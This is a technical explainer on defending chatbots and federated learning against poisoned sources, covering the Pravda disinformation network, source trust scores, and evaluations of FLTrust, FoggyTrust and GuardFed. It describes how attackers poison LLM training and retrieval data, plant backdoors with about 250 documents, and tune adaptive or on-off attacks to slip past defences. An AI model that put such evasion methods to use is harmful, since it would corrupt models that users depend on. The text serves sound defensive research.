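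But a chatbot that can't find a claim on a Pravda page may still find it at its original source. GDI tested a list of 191 excluded sites on Claude, and the list cut the number of answers whose search results included those sites from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar in the two conditions (10 and 13), though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit.

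NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports a better result. Adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models reportedly eliminated the false claims, which ten leading chatbots had repeated in a fifth of their answers. However, NewsGuard sells this kind of data, and it tested claims already known to be false, so a new claim might get through.

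AI companies say little about their own filters. According to InternetUA, OpenAI says that ChatGPT filters harmful content and that the company works to detect covert influence campaigns. Mistral says it is constantly improving its detection of disinformation. Both statements are too general for outsiders to check.

DFRLab recommends auditing public archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out such sites before training, since their influence is expensive to remove afterwards.

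### Claims that arrive through reputable pages

In December 2023, a French Wikipedia user created an article about a naval operation in the Red Sea. The next day, another user cited two pravda-fr.com articles in it, both of which came from pro-Russian Telegram channels. A system that scores whole domains would give the resulting text Wikipedia's trust score, perhaps 0.9, although the information came from a channel that might deserve 0.05.

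The rule suggested earlier for agents' notes also works here. A sentence that depends on a cited source gets the lower of the article's score and the source's score, which is 0.05 here. The rest of the article keeps its 0.9. The system has to check how the page uses the citation, because a page that debunks a Pravda story will often link to it too. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 of the 34 answers that cited the network did not support the claim.

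This rule doesn't work when a page repeats a claim without citing a source. An operation can also build its own reference sites. Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* reports on a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The agency's plans included sites that imitate Wikipedia and about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. A site that looks like an encyclopedia should therefore start with the same low score as any other new site.

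### When no trusted source covers the subject

In a data void, the only page on a subject determines the whole answer even if its source has a trust score of 0.05, because the weighting formula from the first section divides by the total trust.

One remedy is to add a constant $c$ to the total:

$$w_i=\frac{s_i}{c+\sum_j s_j}.$$

The remaining share, $c/(c+\sum_j s_j)$, counts towards not answering. With $c=1$, the untrusted page gets a weight of 0.048, while a single newspaper with a score of 0.9 gets 0.47. A system that accepts a claim only if its supporters have more than 0.4 of the weight would accept the newspaper's claim but not the page's. But 100 Pravda pages with scores of 0.05 would together get 0.83, so the system has to group related sites before weighting them.

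The absence of reports from trusted sources can also be evidence against a claim. If Zelensky had banned Truth Social, major newspapers would almost certainly have reported it. Suppose the chance of such a report was 95%, and newspapers never report bans that didn't happen. Finding no report would then cut the odds of a ban to a twentieth of their previous value. For the capture of a small village, the chance of a report might be only 30%, so finding none would cut the odds by 30%. This reasoning works only if the system has searched the trusted outlets and they have had time to report.

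A model can respond safely without refusing to answer, by naming the source of a claim and saying that the claim is unconfirmed. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and said it had found no independent confirmation. This tells the user more than a refusal would. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence to presenting the capture as a fact. Because answers can vary this much, a builder should handle this in the program around the model. When the trusted share of the weight is too low, the program can require an answer that names the source and says that nobody independent has confirmed the claim.

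## Testing the defence and measuring its cost to honest sources

A trust-weighted defence can fail by giving attackers influence or by taking influence away from honest sources. Published tests mostly measure the first failure. Only two of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed reported how the model performed for individual clients.

### A test in five steps

1. Write down what the attacker has: the number of identities, the price of one more, knowledge of the defence, and patience, meaning how many rounds the attacker will spend behaving well first.
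2. Choose a realistic task and divide the data among the sources as unevenly as in the real system.
3. Train with the defence and with several simpler methods, first without an attack and then with each kind of attacker.
4. Add malicious sources until the defence fails.
5. Run every combination several times with different random choices, and report the spread as well as the average.

The test setup can make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is. Khan and colleagues found that about 30% of the papers they reviewed relied on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is hard to poison whatever the defence. About half gave every client the same mix of data, which makes attackers easier to recognise. About 40% used a slow training algorithm, which makes a defence look weaker because attackers have more rounds to do damage.

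Tests should compare the defence with simpler methods, including plain averaging, training on the reference data alone, and limiting the size of each update without trust scores. If the defence does no better than training on the reference data alone, the builder has no reason to accept outside contributions. If it does no better than a size limit, the trust scores add nothing. Training with all malicious sources removed shows the best result any filter could achieve.

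The builder needs at least four attackers:

| Attacker | What the malicious sources do | What a successful attack suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each one poisons its own data without seeing the others' | The scores don't pick out single bad sources |
| Colluding | All push the same way, with added noise that cancels out | The system counts related sources separately |
| Adaptive | They use the defence's own code to find the most harmful contribution | The defence works only while it is secret |
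| On-off | They behave well for 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds, then attack | Trust falls too slowly |

A basic adaptive attack mixes an honest update with a poisoned one. The tester starts with a little poison, increases it step by step, and keeps the mixture that does the most damage after the defence has weighted it. A defence that rejects pure poison may give nearly full weight to a mixture of one part poison to four parts honest update.

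For each run, the builder should report accuracy without an attack, the attack success rate, the attackers' share of the total weight, and accuracy for each group of honest sources. The weight share helps explain the other results. If the attack fails while the attackers keep most of their weight, something other than the trust weighting, such as the size limit, is stopping it.

A single measurement at the end of training can mislead, because a backdoor may work in one round and not in the next. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recommend averaging the attack success rate over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much it varies. A backdoor whose success rate swings between 10% and 90% would count as 50% with a large spread, regardless of its rate in the final round.

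### How many malicious sources to assume

Many of the experiments described so far made 20% of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that this is far too many for a large system. They put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only change the data on a device, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the device and edits its updates.

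They then tested plain averaging with these shares:

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Poisoned data on 0.1% of clients | Edited updates from 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Customers' purchases | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues overstate the case when they call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, since edited updates lowered accuracy by ten points on one task and nine on another. Their case for simple defences is stronger. With 1% of clients malicious, models trained with robust aggregation rules lost less than one point in most settings, and a plain limit on update size protected the model as well as more elaborate rules did. Limiting how much data each client contributes also worked well against poisoned data.

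The newer study by Chen and colleagues partly supports them. It tested 15 attacks on plain averaging, with 1% to 10% of clients malicious, random selection of clients and no enlarged updates. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong lost much of their effect or visibly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Random selection is a major obstacle for attackers. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in any given round.

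Yet even these two studies, both meant to be realistic, differ on the share by a factor of at least ten. One reason is that the same share costs more in a larger app. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a phone for such an attack costs about $25. At that price, 0.01% of the roughly one billion phones with Google's Gboard keyboard would cost $2.5 million, not counting engineers' pay. In an app with 10,000 users, $2,500 would buy 100 phones, or 1% of the clients.

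Fake clients can take even less effort. *MPAF* (2022) points out that free software can imitate many Android phones on one computer, giving the attacker full control of them without having to evade antivirus software. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places attackers who use fake clients at the low-effort end of its range, since they need little skill and almost no knowledge of the system. In the experiments of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024), 5% fake clients were enough to break every defence tested except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

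Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider has already dealt with fake accounts, and say that a provider who hasn't should do so before using federated learning. The advice is sound, but their figures depend on an identity check that many systems lack. They also study only attacks on overall accuracy, so their results don't show that simple defences stop backdoors.

An identity check can keep out fake clients, but it doesn't stop verified clients from poisoning the model. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a system that admits only verified clients. The system rejected every fake client, and the model scored 0.873 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, almost the same as without an attack (0.874). But when the two largest verified clients reversed their labels, three runs ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Two clients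 were enough because plain averaging gives the largest clients the most weight. When only the largest one reversed its labels, the runs ended at 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480, so the first two runs alone would not have revealed the problem.

For text from the open web, a percentage is the wrong measure, since the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted needed about 250 documents however much clean text there was. The builder should therefore start from what an attacker could afford:

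| System | What one more malicious source costs | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Large phone app that verifies devices | A real phone, or malware on one | 0.1%, 1% and 5% of clients |
| Service with open registration | Almost nothing | As many accounts as the sign-up limits allow, including a majority |
| Group of hospitals or banks | One hacked or dishonest member | One and two members, including the largest |
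| Text from the open web | A domain or a comment | A fixed number of documents, from 250 upwards |

### Honest sources that point in another direction

Under cosine scoring, an honest update at right angles to the server's own update gets a score of zero. Suppose a spam filter has two parameters, one for the phrase "invoice attached" and one for the same phrase in Welsh. In one round, 95 users send the update (1, 0) and five Welsh speakers send (0, 1). Plain averaging would raise the Welsh parameter by 0.05. But if all the reference emails are in English, the server's update is (1, 0) and the Welsh speakers' updates get no weight. The Welsh parameter then never changes, because only the excluded users had evidence about it.

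Most people's mail is mixed, so suppose the five send (0.2, 0.98) instead. Each then has a score of 0.2, and the Welsh number rises by 0.010, a fifth of what plain averaging would give. If adding some Welsh mail to the reference data changes the server's update to (0.95, 0.31), the Welsh number rises by 0.026 instead of 0.010. Overall accuracy would hardly change in any of these cases, since 95% of the users are unaffected.

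Defences that track reputation can permanently reduce an honest source's influence. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) describes a system that accepts updates close to the consensus, raises the reputation of the clients who sent them, and gives reputable clients more influence over the next consensus. The paper reports that the system matched or beat existing defences against adaptive attackers when 6 of 20 clients were malicious. But an honest client with unusual data would lose influence through repeated rejection, just as an attacker would.

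### Scoring sources within groups

One remedy is to compare each source with others like it. The FoggyTrust method gives every group of similar clients its own reference data, runs FLTrust inside the group, and combines the groups' results. On CIFAR-10, *FoggyTrust* divided 100 clients, a fifth of them malicious, into ten groups. Half of each client's pictures came from its group's main class.

| Attack | Accuracy, FLTrust | Accuracy, FoggyTrust |
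|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 54.0% |
| Flipped labels | 52.8% | 50.0% |
| Designed for Krum | 32.1% | 48.4% |
| Designed for the trimmed mean | 32.6% | 51.7% |
| Enlarged updates | 50.4% | 52.1% |

The gains against two attacks are large, but the comparison is uneven because each of the ten groups had 100 reference examples, while FLTrust had 100 in total. When the researchers split 100 examples among the groups in the handwritten-digit test, accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%, compared with 95.2% for FLTrust. They also couldn't reproduce the much higher CIFAR-10 accuracy that Cao and colleagues had reported for FLTrust, possibly because the model or data preparation differed.

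The most realistic test used wildlife photographs from three African reserves. Under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 43.0% and FoggyTrust's from 64.6% to 60.3%. Plain averaging was more accurate than both, with and without an attack, and the two trust methods reduced accuracy more than the attack did. Even within one reserve, the photographs varied a lot with weather, time of day and camera position, so honest clients in a group still looked different from one another.

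None of these attackers adapted their attack to FoggyTrust. An attacker who knew the grouping could register every account in the smallest group, where the fewest honest clients would dilute their influence. The second stage, which combines the groups, has no trust scores to limit the damage. The published results report only one accuracy figure for the whole system, so they don't show whether accuracy improved for the unusual groups.

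### Including fairness in the trust score

*GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on groups directly. One task was to predict from census data whether a person has a high income. The paper compared the percentages of high-earning women and high-earning men whom the model identified correctly. The table shows the gap in percentage points when all clients had a similar mix of data. In the attack, some malicious clients swapped the labels "male" and "female" in their data, while the rest damaged the model's accuracy.

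| Method | Accuracy, no attack | Gap, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.1% | 1.8 | 78.4% | 1.8 |
| Median | 82.6% | 2.8 | 83.4% | 2.0 |
| FLTrust | 82.4% | 27.4 | 81.8% | 21.4 |
| GuardFed | 83.7% | 2.2 | 83.7% | 5.1 |

Without an attack, FLTrust's accuracy was less than one point below plain averaging's, but its gap between women and men was 15 times as large. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The effect depends on the task. On records used to predict reoffending, FLTrust's gap between racial groups was 10.3 points, slightly below plain averaging's 11.8.

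GuardFed multiplies the cosine score by a penalty for unfairness:

$$s_i=\max(0,\cos_i)\;e^{-\tau F_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the gap that client $i$'s model shows on the server's reference data, and $\tau$ sets the severity. With $\tau=5$, a gap of 0.02 lowers the score by 10% and a gap of 0.27 by 74%. The server averages all clients above a threshold equally and ignores the rest. At $\tau=50$, the model broke down completely under attack.

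GuardFed kept the gap below 10 points in every setting tested, but the median did slightly better under attack in the table and needs no reference data. On the reoffending records, however, the gap was 21.1 points for the median and 4.8 for GuardFed. A model that gives everybody the same answer has a gap of zero, so a small gap is only meaningful if the model is also accurate. Li and colleagues therefore disregard the gap when accuracy on the income task is below 80%, which rules out plain averaging under attack.

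The attackers in the tests colluded but didn't adapt to GuardFed's trust score. Because every client above the threshold counts equally, an adaptive attacker would aim to score just above it. GuardFed also protects only groups identified in the reference data, and the tests covered only characteristics with two values.

### When most of the excluded sources are honest

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sources are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious sources and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It flags 19 malicious sources and 49 honest ones, so 72% of the flagged sources are honest. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider one in 1,000 a realistic share for poisoned data. If that share of sources were malicious, about 98% of the flagged sources would be honest.

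Whether to exclude the 68 sources or lower their weight depends on how harm grows with weight. Let $B$ be the benefit from the 49 honest sources at full weight and $H$ the harm from the 19 attackers at full weight. If both are proportional to the weight $w$, the net gain is $(B-H)w$, so full weight is best when $B$ is larger, exclusion is best when $H$ is larger, and no weight in between does better.

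Often, though, the harm grows faster than the weight. Attackers who push together move the model a distance proportional to their weight, and near the best model the error grows with the square of that distance. The net gain is then

$$Bw-Hw^2,\qquad\text{which is greatest at}\qquad w=\frac{B}{2H}$$

If sources given weight $w$ add benefit $wB$ and cause harm $w^2H$, the net gain is greatest at $w = B/(2H)$, or at full weight ($w = 1$) if $B$ is more than twice $H$. With 49 honest sources that each add one unit of benefit at full weight, $B$ is 49. If $H$ is 245, the best weight is 0.1, which gives a net gain of 2.45 units. Excluding the sources gives zero, and full weight gives a net loss of 196 units.

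This leaves out the one attacker the detector missed. If that source pushes in the same direction at full weight, the best weight for the flagged sources falls to about 0.05, and excluding them becomes best once $H$ exceeds about 465. Excluding them is also better when attackers can easily send more material to make up for a low weight, or when a small amount of poison is enough to create a backdoor.

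Lowering the weight recovers only 5% of the lost benefit in this example, so a second check helps much more. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 18 of the 19 attackers again but only two or three of the 49 honest sources. But a Welsh speaker who fails one comparison with English reference data will fail another, so the second check should use different evidence, such as a person's review of what the source sent.

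### Warning signs, appeals and rollback

Once the system is running, the builder can monitor how concentrated the weights are by computing the effective number of sources, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. With 1,000 equally weighted sources, it is 1,000. If one source has half the weight and the other 999 share the rest equally, it is about 4. A sudden fall in this number means a few sources could decide the next update, whether or not they have done anything wrong yet.

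Accounts whose trust scores rise together may belong to one attacker. But honest newcomers start at the same score and climb at a similar rate, so the builder should compare a suspicious group with other newcomers and check whether its members also contribute at the same times or make the same mistakes. A group may be losing influence unfairly if its share of the weight keeps falling while its share of the sources stays the same.

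The builder can also add a few test sources, some with honest but unusual data and some with known poison, and score them without letting them change the model. If the poisoned sources start to score as high as the honest ones, the defence has stopped working, even if accuracy hasn't fallen yet.

Excluded sources need a way to appeal. A person should review each appeal using evidence that the original score didn't include, and a source that wins should get back the trust it had. The reply should give a general reason but not the exact score or threshold, because attackers can appeal too and would use those details to adjust their next attempt. Many honest sources will never appeal, and phone users may not know that a server has been excluding their contributions. The builder should therefore also review a random sample of excluded sources, which can include those that don't appeal and provides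 an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

When a trusted source turns out to be malicious, lowering its score doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. The builder should keep old versions of the model and a record of who contributed to each round and with what weight. The server can then return to the last version saved before the source joined and repeat the later training without it. Khan and colleagues describe FLDetector, a defence that restarts training after it finds and removes malicious clients.

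Repeating all the training is slow, so another method, FedRecover, estimates most of the updates from stored ones. The server asks the remaining clients for real updates in the first rounds, at regular intervals after that, whenever an estimate looks abnormal, and in a final tuning phase. Khan and colleagues tested one set-up with 2,000 rounds, in which clients would have had to compute real updates in about 220, not counting those needed for abnormal estimates and the final phase.

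FedRecover must store every update from every round, which takes about 4 terabytes for a model with 10 million parameters and 100 clients over 1,000 rounds. It also needs clients that take part regularly, so it suits a group of hospitals better than millions of phones. It removes only the attackers already identified, so any others will help train the recovered model.
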